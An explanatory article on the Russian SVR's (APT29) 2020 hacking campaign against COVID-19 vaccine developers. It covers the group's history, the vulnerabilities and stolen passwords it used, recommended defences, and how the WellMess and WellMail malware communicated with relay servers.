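# The 2020 Russian intelligence campaign against COVID-19 vaccine research

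## Russia's foreign intelligence service and the vaccine race of 2020

On 16 July 2020 Britain, Canada and the United States accused Russian intelligence of using hackers to target COVID-19 vaccine research. The accusation appeared in the NCSC's *Advisory* (2020), a technical warning that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) and two US agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies wrote that a hacking group known to analysts as APT29 had targeted vaccine developers in all three countries throughout 2020, "highly likely" to steal information and intellectual property. They judged the group to be "almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services" but did not say which service. CSE added that the hacking hindered the response to the pandemic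 at a time when researchers needed every resource. Russia rejected the accusation as groundless, according to DW's *Russian hackers accused of targeting vaccine research*. In April 2021 the FBI and DHS's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Cyber Operations* (2021) identified APT29 as the SVR, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

### The SVR and scientific espionage

Russia has three main intelligence services: the SVR, the GRU and the FSB. The SVR is the civilian service that works abroad. It was the First Chief Directorate, the foreign arm of the Soviet KGB, until the KGB was broken up after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Foreign Intelligence Services* (2025). The GRU is the military intelligence service. It belongs to the General Staff, was never part of the KGB, and commands special forces as well as spies. The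 FSB inherited most of the KGB's domestic work but increasingly operates abroad too, especially in former Soviet countries. All three run hacking units and compete with each other for money and the president's attention.

GRU and SVR hackers behave differently. In the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Cyber Units* (2022), the GRU's units come across as brazen. The US government holds one of them responsible for releasing stolen emails during the 2016 presidential election, and has indicted its members over NotPetya, a destructive program that hit Ukraine in June 2017 and spread around the world. SVR hackers mostly collect intelligence and try to stay unnoticed for as long as they can. A GRU break-in would lead a vaccine developer to fear wrecked systems or leaked files, while an SVR break-in suggests quiet copying. The British account fits the SVR's pattern. PoliticsHome reported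 that the attackers were accused of trying to steal information about vaccine research and supply chains, not of trying to disrupt the work.

Four days after the advisory, Arkhipov, Fedorinova and Baker (2020), in *Russia's effort to beat the West to a COVID-19 vaccine*, mistakenly described APT29 as part of Russian military intelligence, the GRU.

A law that President Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1996 lists scientific and technological espionage among the SVR's functions. The agency's Soviet predecessor did the same work on a very large scale. Weiss describes the best-documented case in *The Farewell Dossier*. By 1970 the Soviet leadership knew that its industry trailed the West, by more than a decade in computers and microelectronics. It set up Directorate T, a new unit inside the KGB's First Chief Directorate, to collect Western research. Two state bodies, one for science and one for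 the arms industry, told Directorate T what they wanted, and its officers abroad, known as Line X, collected it. They posed as members of trade and scientific delegations. In one agricultural delegation of 100 people that visited the United States, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A Soviet guest at the aircraft maker Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

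The West learned how large the operation was in 1981, when French intelligence recruited Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer whose job was to evaluate what Directorate T brought in. Vetrov photographed 4,000 KGB documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers and led Weiss to conclude that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection requirements. That figure seems to rest on the KGB's own summary reports, and the KGB had every reason to report success. Weiss, who worked on the US National Security Council staff and proposed the scheme by which the CIA later fed Line X sabotaged products, was not a neutral observer either. Still, the documents leave little doubt that the KGB ran scientific theft as an organised programme, with a list of what to steal.

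Soviet technology espionage did not close the gap with the West. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, science adviser to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed Western standards in computers and microelectronics by 15 years. US export controls and CIA sabotage explain some of that lag. Weiss also stresses that Soviet managers had difficulty turning laboratory results into products.

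The SVR has continued to recruit human sources alongside its hacking. In December 2020 the Dutch domestic intelligence service, AIVD (2020), announced that it had disrupted the work of an SVR officer accredited as a diplomat at the Russian embassy in The Hague. He had built a substantial network of sources who worked or had worked in the Dutch high-tech sector, and he had paid some of them. Two Russian intelligence officers had to leave the country.

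### APT29 before 2020

"APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled, well-funded group, usually working for a state, that gets into a network and stays there. The number 29 comes from one company's running list of such groups. The US non-profit MITRE updates a public catalogue of hacking groups called MITRE ATT&CK. Its entry *APT29* (2017) dates the group's activity to at least 2008 and lists its usual targets as government networks in Europe and NATO countries, research institutes and think tanks.

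*Threat Actor Profile* (2024), from the US health department's cybersecurity centre (HC3), lists the group's main incidents. In 2014 the group attacked a private research institute in Washington. In 2015 it used deceptive emails to enter the Pentagon's network and tested passing instructions to its malware through dummy Twitter accounts. It also broke into the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, in an intrusion that began in the summer of 2015, according to MITRE. In 2017 it targeted the Norwegian government and several Dutch ministries. In 2019 it compromised three ministries in EU countries and an EU member state's embassy in Washington.

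Nearly everything on that list is political or diplomatic. Vaccine laboratories seem like a departure, though the NCSC did include healthcare and energy among the group's usual interests. In 2018 a Dutch newspaper reported that Dutch intelligence had got inside the SVR's hacking infrastructure and passed what it learned to the US government. The Congressional Research Service notes that private security firms saw the group become less active afterwards, before its operations picked up again.

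MITRE lists 14 names for the group besides APT29. HC3 lists 29 besides Midnight Blizzard, though one of HC3's is only the group's catalogue number in MITRE's database. The group has so many names because no authority assigns them. Each security company groups similar break-ins among its own customers and labels them under its own scheme. CrowdStrike calls Russian groups bears, hence Cozy Bear. "The Dukes" comes from a family of malware with names such as MiniDuke and CosmicDuke. Microsoft alone has used Yttrium, Nobelium and Midnight Blizzard. Some entries on HC3's list are names of single operations or pieces of malware that later writers mistook for names of the group.

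Another, better reason for the many names is that analysts who find a new break-in often cannot tell who did it, and a provisional label is more honest than a guess. Industry reports used the names UNC2452 ("UNC" is short for "uncategorised"), Nobelium, StellarParticle, Dark Halo and SolarStorm for the large espionage operation through the US software company SolarWinds that came to light in December 2020. These names became synonyms for APT29 after the US and British governments attributed the operation to the SVR in April 2021.

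### The vaccine race

In the spring of 2020 nobody knew whether any vaccine against COVID-19 would work. A candidate vaccine normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 looks for an immune response in hundreds, and phase 3 tests whether people given the vaccine fall ill less often than people given a placebo, in a trial of many thousands. Each phase usually takes months or years, but in 2020 developers ran them back to back or overlapped them.

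The US company Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March. The University of Oxford began its trial in late April and licensed its vaccine to the drug company AstraZeneca. By July the vaccine was one of the world's leading candidates. Pfizer, another US company, was testing a vaccine with its German partner BioNTech, and Imperial College London had a second British candidate. In Canada, the Quebec company Medicago started its first human trial in July, and the country was also due to host trials of a vaccine from the Chinese company CanSino.

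Arkhipov and colleagues quote a deputy prime minister as saying that Russia had 26 experimental vaccines in development. The leading one came from the Gamaleya Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Moscow, and was funded by the Russian Direct Investment Fund. It used adenoviruses, a family of common cold viruses, to carry the coronavirus's spike protein into the body and provoke an immune response. Gamaleya had already made an Ebola vaccine with this technique. The timetable alarmed outside experts. By 20 July the institute had completed a phase 1 trial in 50 people, all members of the Russian military, but had published no results. Kirill Dmitriev, the fund's chief executive, said that phase 3 would begin on 3 August in Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and that Russia could roll the vaccine out as soon as September. He said Russia could make 30 million doses at home and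 170 million abroad. Peter Shapiro, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, thought a Russian vaccine by September was unrealistic, but warned that Russia might approve one for political reasons. Russia registered the Gamaleya vaccine on 11 August, before there were any phase 3 results.

Dmitriev said Russia had no need to steal vaccine research because AstraZeneca had already agreed to let the Russian company R-Pharm manufacture the Oxford vaccine and was handing over the whole process. The deal did exist, but it covered only one vaccine, and knowing how to make a vaccine does not reveal how well that vaccine, or any other, is doing in trials.

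Trial results were valuable to any government that year because governments had to order vaccines before the results came in. In May 2020 the United States pledged up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca for 300 million doses of a vaccine that volunteers had first received about four weeks earlier. A health ministry that learned in June that one candidate gave older people weak protection, or that another needed two doses, could have changed its orders and reassigned factory space well before its rivals. Governments that acted late had to compete for supply, and Arkhipov and colleagues saw a real chance that Russia would struggle to obtain successful foreign vaccines.

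The results also mattered to the scientists. CanSino's vaccine, like Gamaleya's, used a human adenovirus, and its early trial showed a weaker effect in some people who had already met that virus as a common cold. Gamaleya was testing two different adenoviruses to get round precisely this problem. CanSino published its finding, so nobody had to steal it, but it is a fair example of how one developer's data could save another a costly mistake. (Whether the Russian vaccine gained anything from theft is a separate matter.)

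China was also a suspect. In May 2020 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security warned that hackers linked to China were trying to break into American organisations researching COVID-19, according to Silicon UK's *Coronavirus*.

### Terms for the break-ins

Accounts of the campaign refer to spear-phishing, which means sending a deceptive email to a chosen person, usually to get a password. The email might direct a scientist to a copy of the laboratory's login page that sends whatever the scientist types to the attacker. Spear-phishing requires researching the target, but its victims are much more likely to be deceived than those of ordinary phishing, which sends the same email to thousands of people at once.

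A VPN (virtual private network) appliance is a device at the edge of an organisation's network through which staff log in from outside. It has to be reachable from the whole internet so that staff can use it from home. Attackers can therefore also reach any flaw in its software, and may get in without fooling anybody. Manufacturers issue patches to fix flaws, but each organisation has to install them, and many are slow to do so. The pandemic made this worse by sending office workers home. In the spring of 2020 NCSC and CISA warned that state-backed hackers were scanning the external websites of targeted companies for unpatched flaws, including known ones in remote-access products from Citrix, Pulse Secure, Fortinet and Palo Alto.

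Malware is any program that works against the owner of the machine it runs on. The relevant kind here is a remote-control tool, which runs on an infected computer, carries out the attackers' commands and sends files back. It gets its commands from a control server, a computer on the internet that the attackers own, rent or have hijacked. Control servers also help investigators, because two pieces of malware that connect to the same server probably have the same operator.

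Active Directory is the Microsoft system in which most large organisations keep their accounts and permissions. When an employee logs in or opens a shared folder, Active Directory checks whether this is allowed. An intruder who takes control of it can pose as almost anyone in the organisation, including its network administrators, and can create accounts for regaining access later.

### Chronology

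- July 2018: Researchers at JPCERT, Japan's computer emergency centre, and at the Japanese security company LAC published the first reports on a piece of malware they called WellMess, which had turned up in attacks on Japanese firms. At that point nobody tied it to a particular group.
- February 2020: The attacks on vaccine research began at about this time, going by PoliticsHome, which reported in July that they were few, highly targeted and spread over the previous five months.
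- April 2020: The NCSC and CISA warned that state-backed hackers and criminals were exploiting the pandemic.
- 16 July 2020: The British, Canadian and US agencies published their advisory and publicly connected WellMess, and a related tool called WellMail, with APT29 for the first time.
- 15 April 2021: The White House attributed the SolarWinds operation to the SVR. Its hackers had slipped their own code into SolarWinds' network-monitoring software and were using it to enter numerous networks in the spring and summer of 2020, while the vaccine campaign was under way.
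- 26 April 2021: The FBI and DHS described the WellMess break-ins at vaccine developers in a paper on the SVR's hacking, and so put the SVR's name to the campaign.

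## How the intruders got in and what they searched for

The hackers usually got into a vaccine developer's network through a publicly known flaw in software that the developer had not updated. The FBI and DHS reported this in April 2021, based on the FBI's investigation. The agencies never published a case history of any named victim, so any account of a typical break-in is pieced together from their general descriptions of the campaign.

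### Scanning and entry

The attackers began by scanning for vulnerable machines. Scanning software contacts a list of internet addresses and records what responds, often including the product and its version, so attackers can pick out machines with known flaws. According to the NCSC, APT29 routinely scanned very widely and broke into whatever was vulnerable. Against vaccine researchers it was more selective. It ran basic scans of specific addresses that the organisations owned, then attacked the vulnerable services it found with public exploits, which are attack methods that have already been published. This takes little skill, but the group chose these victims deliberately, since somebody had to list vaccine organisations and look up their addresses.

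The NCSC named four flaws the group had used to gain initial access and said there were others. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Russian SVR Targets U.S. and Allied Networks* (2021) has a short technical description of each. *Top Routinely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021), by CISA, Australia's ACSC, the NCSC and the FBI, has more on what intruders gained from the Citrix, Pulse Secure and Fortinet flaws.

| Product | What it does | What the flaw gave an outsider |
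|---|---|---|
| Citrix Application Delivery Controller and Gateway | Spreads incoming traffic across an organisation's servers and lets staff log in remotely | The ability to run commands on the device |
| Pulse Connect Secure | VPN appliance | Files from the device, including its users' unencrypted passwords |
| Fortinet FortiGate | Firewall with a built-in VPN | Files from the device, including the usernames and passwords of active users |
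| Zimbra Collaboration Suite | Email server with shared office tools | Not spelled out by the agencies; flaws of this type typically let an outsider read files on the server |

The NCSC listed these as flaws the group had used successfully, but did not match them to particular victims. A year later CISA, ACSC, NCSC and FBI wrote that state-backed hackers had used the Citrix, Pulse Secure and Fortinet flaws, among others, against organisations that included vaccine developers. They did not say this of the Zimbra flaw, so the evidence that it was used in the vaccine break-ins is weaker.

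Fixes for the three remote-access products were available by about the time the campaign began. Pulse Secure released its fix on 24 April 2019, according to CISA's *Continued Exploitation of Pulse Secure VPN Vulnerability*, but four months later the security firm Bad Packets counted more than 14,500 vulnerable servers worldwide. Fortinet had also issued a fix by October 2019, when the NCSC warned in its *Alert* (2019) that state-backed groups were exploiting both products and that healthcare and academic organisations were among those affected. Citrix's customers had less time. The flaw became public on 17 December 2019 (ACSC 2020), and the first full fixes came out on 19 January 2020, with the rest due by the end of that month, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Citrix security advisory* (2020). Until a fix came out, customers had only a temporary workaround. A developer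 breached through one of these flaws in the spring of 2020 had either not installed the fix or had its passwords stolen before installing it.

The SVR relied on old, published flaws even though it had better tools. NSA, CISA and FBI also list a flaw in VMware's login software that it exploited before a fix existed. But an unpublished flaw is hard to find and may become useless once a victim notices the attack. Published flaws take almost no effort to obtain, and because criminals and other states use the same ones, they make it harder for investigators to identify the attacker. The Citrix flaw was the most exploited of 2020, according to US government analysis. The group probably used easy methods on vaccine developers because they worked.

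The other way in was spear-phishing. The NCSC wrote only that the group used it to get passwords for login pages that anyone on the internet could reach, such as a webmail or VPN page. The FBI found that the group "normally" got in through an unpatched flaw, which suggests that phishing was less common, though the agencies published no breakdown.

Some vaccine developers may also have faced password spraying, in which attackers try one common password on many accounts, then another, slowly enough that no account locks. In May 2020 the NCSC and CISA were investigating large-scale spraying against healthcare bodies in several countries. They did not say who was behind it, and the July advisory does not list spraying among APT29's methods.

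### Passwords kept for later

The NCSC thought it likely that, once inside, the hackers kept their access by installing further tools, obtaining genuine passwords, or both. In some cases they installed the remote-control malware WellMess or WellMail.

Intruders who log in with a genuine password are harder to detect than those who use malware, because they look like employees. CISA's *Continued Threat Actor Exploitation Post Pulse Secure VPN Patching* describes break-ins at US government and commercial organisations where ordinary antivirus and monitoring products missed the intruders for this reason. CISA did not attribute these break-ins to the SVR, and some of the intruders were criminals installing ransomware. The location a login comes from might reveal an intruder, but the NCSC judged that APT29 probably hid its location with anonymising services. In two other SVR cases, the FBI found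 the hackers working from rented servers in the victim's own country.

The NCSC noted that the group's broad scanning could give it access to a large number of systems around the world, many of no immediate intelligence value. It added that the group "may maintain a store of stolen credentials" so that it could enter those systems if they became relevant later.

Suppose a university department was studying coronaviruses in the autumn of 2019 and had an unpatched Pulse Secure appliance. Few intelligence services would have been interested in its files, but a group that scans the internet in bulk could still have collected its staff's passwords, along with those of thousands of other organisations. In December the department installs the fix, and in March its work becomes a national priority for many governments. The group can then find the department's passwords among those it has already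 stolen and log in without having to break in.

Patching would not have helped the department. CISA found intruders using stolen Active Directory passwords months after the victim had patched its Pulse Secure appliance. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore warned organisations that patching would not remove the risk from anything stolen beforehand.

An organisation judging its exposure should consider whether a foreign service might want its data at any time before stolen passwords stop working, because intelligence priorities can change faster than a security department can respond. In 2019, most vaccine researchers could reasonably have thought that no foreign service wanted their data. By May 2020, the NCSC and CISA thought the pandemic had probably given state-backed hackers new intelligence requirements. They also warned that such groups see supply chains as a weak link, so a company that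 makes glass vials or handles trial paperwork can become of interest as suddenly as a laboratory.

Later evidence about the SVR fits the idea of a stockpile. *Update on SVR Cyber Operations and Vulnerability Exploitation* (2024), by the FBI, the NSA, the US military's Cyber National Mission Force and NCSC-UK, divides the service's victims into "targets of intent", which it wants to spy on, and "targets of opportunity", which only have a vulnerable system facing the internet. Almost any organisation could be in the second group, whose systems the SVR uses to host tools or to attack others. The update still lists the FortiGate flaw among those the SVR was capable of exploiting and interested in.

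The NCSC said only that the group may keep a store of stolen passwords. Neither it nor the FBI has cited a vaccine developer that the group entered with a password stolen before the pandemic. The targeted scanning of 2020 suggests that the group lacked working passwords for at least some victims, since it would have had less need to look for flaws if it had them. Some stolen passwords may also have stopped working because staff left or the passwords expired. The group plausibly keeps such a store, and defenders should plan for one, but the public record does not establish that the group used it in this campaign.

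### The research repository and Active Directory

After deploying WellMess, the hackers targeted each organisation's vaccine research repository (its central store of data and documents) and its Active Directory servers, according to the FBI and DHS. The agencies did not describe what the repositories contained, and the word "targeted" leaves unclear how often the hackers reached the repositories or the servers.

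The two targets are connected because the repository holds the research and Active Directory typically controls who can open it. An intruder starts with whatever access the first stolen password or hijacked device provides, perhaps the account of a payroll employee who isn't allowed to read trial data. The intruder could then steal scientists' passwords one at a time, but each might open only one project. Taking over Active Directory is more efficient because it gives access to everything at once.

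*Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), joint guidance from agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, explains that every ordinary user account has enough permission to find and exploit weaknesses in Active Directory. Large organisations have thousands of accounts, machines and groups whose permissions overlap in ways nobody has fully mapped. Intruders map them, and sometimes come to understand the network better than its owners do.

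For some victims, the initial break-in may have immediately given the intruders control of Active Directory. When CISA exploited the Pulse Secure flaw on its own test network, it obtained plain-text Active Directory passwords, including that of the administrator who controlled the whole network.

Control of Active Directory also helps an intruder stay in a network. Some of the methods it makes possible get around two-factor login, and many survive the usual clean-up. Skilled intruders can remain for months or years, and removing them may require resetting every password or rebuilding the system. Lasting access would have been important to anyone spying on vaccine trials, because results come in over months. Moscow would have learned little about how well a vaccine worked from a copy of the repository made in April. To find that out, its spies would have needed access in the summer and autumn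 too.

The FBI called the focus on on-premises systems a departure from the SVR's historic methods. On-premises systems are machines an organisation runs itself, unlike cloud services such as Microsoft's hosted email, which it rents. From 2018 the FBI had seen the SVR move from planting malware on victims' networks to targeting cloud accounts, particularly email. In one 2018 case the hackers guessed an administrator's weak password, used that account to change the permissions on chosen mailboxes, and read them. They kept returning to the account to add mailboxes and drop those that no longer interested them. The FBI and DHS thought the cloud probably attracted the SVR because victims defended, monitored and understood it poorly.

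In the vaccine break-ins, by contrast, the intruders put malware on the victims' own machines and searched for stored files instead of mail. The agencies took this as a likely sign that the SVR was developing new methods, but the change was mainly from the group's habits of the previous two years. In the same paper, the agencies recall that before 2018 security companies knew the group for its custom tools and for moving through victims' networks undetected, which sounds much like the vaccine campaign.

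A simpler explanation is that the hackers went where the information was. A foreign ministry's secrets are mostly in its email, while a laboratory probably keeps its most valuable data on its own servers. In the SVR's other big operation, in the same spring and summer of 2020, hackers who entered networks through SolarWinds software went after email accounts, many of them in the cloud. The SVR was using both approaches at once, which suggests that it chose between them according to the target.

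### The intruders who came back

The FBI and DHS also describe an SVR break-in where the victim removed the hackers, who then got back in the same way. They present this case separately from the WellMess break-ins and do not name the victim or its industry, so it is unclear whether the victim was a vaccine developer.

The hackers entered through the Citrix flaw while it was a "zero-day", meaning that Citrix had not yet dealt with it. They first got in by January 2020 at the latest, when Citrix released fixes. If the FBI meant that the flaw was still secret, they got in before Citrix disclosed it on 17 December 2019. Either way, they entered before the campaign against vaccine research, which seems to have begun in about February.

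The flaw exposed users' passwords. The hackers logged in with them and established themselves on several machines that did not require a second proof of identity. They then tried to open web-based resources in the parts of the network that would interest a foreign intelligence service. The victim noticed and tried to evict them without knowing how they had entered, and they got back in through the same flaw in the same VPN appliance. The eviction succeeded only after the victim identified the appliance and removed it from the network.

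Even cleaning infected machines and changing every password would not have been enough while the appliance remained in service, because the hackers could have used it to collect the new passwords too. Vaccine developers faced the same danger in principle, since the Citrix flaw was on the NCSC's list, but no agency has reported that this happened to any of them.

### Defences against each step

Organisations cannot prevent scanning, but they can reduce what it finds. The agencies advise switching off services that do not need to be reachable from the internet, restricting the others to trusted networks where possible, and placing any that must stay public on a network segment separate from internal systems.

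Prompt patching would have stopped most of the entries that relied on published flaws. For Pulse Secure, CISA knew of no workable alternative to patching. The NCSC acknowledged in 2019 that patching is not always straightforward and can disrupt a business, and a laboratory whose staff had just started working from home might understandably have hesitated to take its VPN offline. But an organisation that patched late also had to reset the passwords of everyone who used the device, a step that was easy to miss but the only one on the list that makes stolen passwords useless.

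Two-factor login, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, would have been the best defense against both phishing and stored passwords. The NCSC recommended it in October 2019 and again in the July 2020 advisory, along with never punishing staff for clicking on a phishing link, so that people report mistakes quickly. Two-factor login works only if there are no exceptions. The victim in the 2018 case used it but had accidentally exempted the administrator's account. The hackers also got into ordinary accounts, apparently by posing as old email programs that could not handle a second factor.

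Requiring two-factor login on internal systems and giving each account only the access it needs would have made it harder for the hackers to move towards the repository and Active Directory. Neither measure is guaranteed to work once an intruder controls Active Directory, so the agencies also recommend monitoring. Administrators can watch for network-scanning tools, disguised commands in PowerShell (the scripting tool built into Windows), and machines whose security software suddenly stops reporting. The July advisory included NCSC rules for detecting WellMess on an infected machine, but by then the campaign had been running for about five months.

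NSA, CISA and FBI advise victims to establish the full extent of a break-in before they start removing the intruders, and to discuss it only through channels outside the affected network. In the SolarWinds break-ins, the hackers got into the email of IT staff, and the FBI suspects they read it partly to find out whether anyone had noticed them.

In the Citrix case, no patch existed when the SVR first broke into the network, so patching would not have kept it out. Two-factor login on the internal machines might well have limited the damage, since the hackers settled on the ones that lacked it.

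## How the WellMess and WellMail malware worked

The hackers used WellMess and WellMail to control infected machines remotely. Neither can do anything that an ordinary administrator's tool can't. The developers put most of their effort into hiding the traffic between the infected machine and its operator.

### WellMess before the pandemic

The Japanese security company LAC found WellMess two years before the campaign against vaccine research. *Let's go with a Go RAT!* (Ishikawa and Nagano, 2018), a conference talk by two LAC employees, described several break-ins that the company had handled since January 2018. ("RAT" is short for "remote access trojan".) No security software detected the program until LAC published an analysis of it. The NCSC dates that publication to July 2018, but LAC's *サイバー救急センターレポート 第3号* (2018), an issue of its incident-response report, has 14 June on its cover. JPCERT/CC's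 *Malware “WellMess” Targeting Linux and Windows* followed on 6 July.

The name WellMess comes from a function inside the program. Ishikawa and Nagano took it to be short for "welcome message", because the code uses many terms from internet chat rooms, such as "bot", "chat" and "join".

Most copies are written in Go, a programming language from Google that lets developers build Windows and Linux versions of a program from the same code. PwC (2020), an accounting and consulting firm with a team that tracks hacking groups, found 32-bit and 64-bit copies of WellMess for both systems. This suited the hackers because many servers use Linux, while most office computers use Windows. Lee, Rascagneres and Ventura, researchers at Cisco's security group Talos, examined a Linux copy with the file name QnapSSL. QNAP makes storage devices that offices use for shared files, so the hackers may have intended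 this copy for one of them. Ishikawa and Nagano also list network storage among the systems that WellMess could run on.

Go programs are large because each one contains all the libraries it needs. JPCERT/CC's copies of the malware were larger than 3 megabytes. One Linux copy in CISA's *MAR-10296782-2.v1*, a technical report that accompanied the July 2020 advisory, was 6.9 megabytes.

A second version uses .NET, Microsoft's programming framework, and runs only on Windows. The copy CISA examined was just 172 kilobytes. Its file details matched those of the Windows tool that manages power settings, and its working part stayed encrypted until the program ran. LAC saw the .NET version in only a few cases. JPCERT/CC could not explain why the hackers had two versions, but thought they picked one to suit the target.

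When WellMess runs an ordinary command, it starts a new process, which security software can log. CISA found that the .NET version could also run PowerShell scripts inside its own memory without starting a new process, which made this activity harder to notice. Ishikawa and Nagano did not find this feature in the Go version, but that version could still start PowerShell as an ordinary program, since it runs any command it receives.

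### What WellMess could do

WellMess can run commands on an infected machine and return the output, write files to the machine, and send files from it to the operator. The operator can also change the encryption key, the browser name that the program gives to web servers, and the size and timing of its messages. The published lists of its functions include none for stealing passwords or destroying data.

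Ishikawa and Nagano also found no function in WellMess for spreading from one machine to another. In some of LAC's cases, the hackers moved between machines using gost, a freely available program that tunnels network traffic. To get from an infected machine at a vaccine developer to the research repository or the Active Directory servers, the hackers therefore needed stolen passwords or other tools. The missing functions hardly limited them, because they could send any tool they wanted through WellMess.

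### The four-step exchange

The infected machine always opens the connection, since firewalls usually block connections from outside but let staff browse the web. In the original design, WellMess sends a POST request, the kind a browser sends when somebody submits a web form. It puts the contents of its message in the body of the request and uses the cookie, a short piece of text that browsers send with a request, to identify the infected machine and the type of message.

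Ishikawa and Nagano divided the exchange into four steps:

| Step | What the infected machine sends | What the control server returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Session key | A new AES key, under RSA encryption, and a label with an identifier for the machine, under RC6 | An acknowledgement, under RC6 |
| 2. Host details | The computer's name, the user's name and the network domain, under RSA, and a label under RC6 | An acknowledgement |
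| 3. Request for a command | A label that signals readiness, under RC6, with no real content in the body | A command, under AES |
| 4. Result | The command's output, under AES, and a label with the number of the piece, under RC6 | An acknowledgement |

The program then keeps requesting commands and returning results. If the server has no command waiting, the program sends a short message containing the words "Missed me?" to keep the connection alive.

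WellMess encrypts commands and results with AES, a fast general-purpose cipher. Both ends need the same AES key, so WellMess generates one on the infected machine and encrypts it with RSA so that no one can read it on the way to the operator. RSA uses a pair of keys. WellMess contains the public key, which can only encrypt, and the operator keeps the private key that decrypts. RSA is too slow for large files, and WellMess uses it only for the AES key and the short list of host details. It encrypts the labels with RC6, using a single key that the developers built into the program.

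Anyone with a copy of the malware can extract the RC6 key, and JPCERT/CC published a script that uses it to read the labels. The commands and results are much better protected, because an investigator with both the malware and a full recording of its traffic still lacks the private RSA key needed to recover the AES key that encrypts them. The best chance is to examine the infected machine while the malware is running, when the AES key should still be in memory.

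LAC's analysts read the traffic another way, by building their own control server with the RC6 key from the malware and replacing the public RSA key with one of theirs. The malware then sent them an AES key they could decrypt. They demonstrated this at the conference but did not share the code, citing Japanese restrictions on passing on malicious software.

JPCERT/CC differs from LAC on one point, reporting that RSA rather than AES protected the results of commands. LAC is probably right, because the .NET code that CISA published also uses the AES key for messages to the server.

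The identifier in LAC's sample seems to contain a programming mistake. WellMess was apparently supposed to send a hash of the machine's details, which is a short fingerprint computed from them. Instead, this sample sent the computer's and user's names in a simple encoding, followed by the hash of an empty input. The .NET version hashed the details correctly.

WellMess also disguises the encrypted data, presumably because monitoring software could easily pick out a long unbroken string of random characters. The program swaps a few of the symbols, breaks the string into pieces of about three to eight characters, and puts spaces between the pieces and a full stop after every fifth piece or so. At a glance, the result looks like sentences in an unfamiliar language. The program also splits the label into two cookies with random names.

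### Large files and other channels

WellMess divides long messages into numbered pieces. In the .NET copy that CISA analysed, the developers had set the maximum size of a piece at 5,000,000 bytes, or about 5 megabytes. A trial protocol would normally fit into one piece, while a 1-gigabyte dataset would take at least 200. The operator could change this initial limit remotely, and it does not show how much the hackers took. PwC thought the server sent data in pieces to avoid alerting tools that watch for large transfers. Sending stolen files in pieces would have had the same advantage.

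The 2018 copies of WellMess communicated only over HTTP, the ordinary web channel. PwC analysed a copy that first surfaced in April 2020 and found two more channels, which the operator could switch on or off. One was HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Normally only the website has to present a certificate to prove its identity. WellMess required both sides to present one, and either side dropped the connection if the other's certificate was wrong. Because HTTPS already encrypts the traffic, WellMess did not need its own AES key on this channel.

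The third channel was DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The infected machine encodes its data as the first part of a website name and looks that name up. The lookup passes through ordinary DNS servers until it reaches the one responsible for the domain, which the hackers control, and a command can come back in the reply. The infected machine never has to connect to the hackers' server directly, and an organisation can hardly block DNS altogether. However, a website name can hold very little data. The hackers had switched this channel off in PwC's copy, so PwC worked out the method from the code.

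CISA examined a Linux copy of WellMess that first tried one server through port 53, which normally carries DNS traffic, and then fell back to another through port 443, which carries HTTPS. The traffic on port 53 consisted of ordinary WellMess web requests, not DNS lookups. CISA thought the developers chose these ports because routers were likely to leave them open, but noted that such an outgoing connection on port 53 is unusual and could look suspicious to a defender.

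PwC noted that the group had abandoned some earlier tools but kept improving WellMess even after LAC and JPCERT/CC had exposed it.

### The relay servers

WellMess was designed so that investigators who got hold of a control server would find few stolen files on it and little to help them trace the operator. In August, PwC (2020) reported that most copies of WellMess contained the same folder path. A search for other files with that path found a program that the July advisory had not listed. PwC judged that this program was highly likely to be control-server software, and that it only relayed messages to and from another machine.

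When an infected machine sends a message, the relay uses its own copy of the RC6 key to read the label and saves the message in a folder named "A", which PwC took to stand for "answers". The relay cannot decrypt the contents because it has neither the private RSA key nor the AES key. Commands for the infected machines wait in a folder named "Q", for "questions". When a machine requests a command, the relay checks this folder for a file with the machine's identifier and sends that file.

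The relay also accepts instructions that WellMess never sends, such as to hand over stored answers, accept new questions and delete files. PwC inferred that a second machine, also controlled by the hackers, used these instructions to exchange messages with the relay. The second machine presumably had the keys, or passed the messages to someone who did. Nobody has published the second machine's software, so its role remains an inference, though it is hard to see why else the relay would accept these instructions.

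With the relay, the hackers did not have to be online at the same time as the infected machines. It could collect results overnight for someone to read in the morning, and hold commands for a machine that was switched off. It also separated the hackers from the infected machines. If a hosting company shut a relay down, the hackers would lose the uncollected messages and contact with any infected machine that had no other address to try, but their keys and other files would be safe.

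The address inside the malware led investigators only to the relay, where the stolen material was unreadable. Tracing the operators from there was also difficult. PwC (2020) reported in September that many connections to the control servers came from commercial VPN services, which hide a user's location, and others from Tor, which does the same by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. PwC thought the operators probably used both, so that one would still hide them if the other failed.

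However, the relay saved the internet address of each infected machine beside its messages, and it logged connections. An agency that seized a relay could therefore find out which organisations to warn, even if it did not learn what the hackers had stolen.

### WellMail

The NCSC named WellMail after the word "mail" in its file paths and its use of port 25, the usual port for email between servers. WellMail does not send email. According to CISA's *MAR-10296782-3.v1*, it uses port 25 because routers are likely to leave it open.

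WellMail is written in Go, like most copies of WellMess, but its published copies run only on Linux. Analysts have had few copies to study. The two files in CISA's report are the same program before and after compression, according to the NCSC's list, and PwC examined one other copy.

WellMail first sends the server the infected machine's internet address, the current user's name and a hash that serves as an identifier. It then contacts the server repeatedly, with short random pauses, to request a script. Each request contains 1,847 bytes of random filler and a cookie named "script". If a script is waiting, the server returns it in compressed form. WellMail unpacks the script, saves it to disk and runs it in the Linux shell, then compresses the output and sends it back in a message named "inbox". If the script fails, WellMail sends an error instead.

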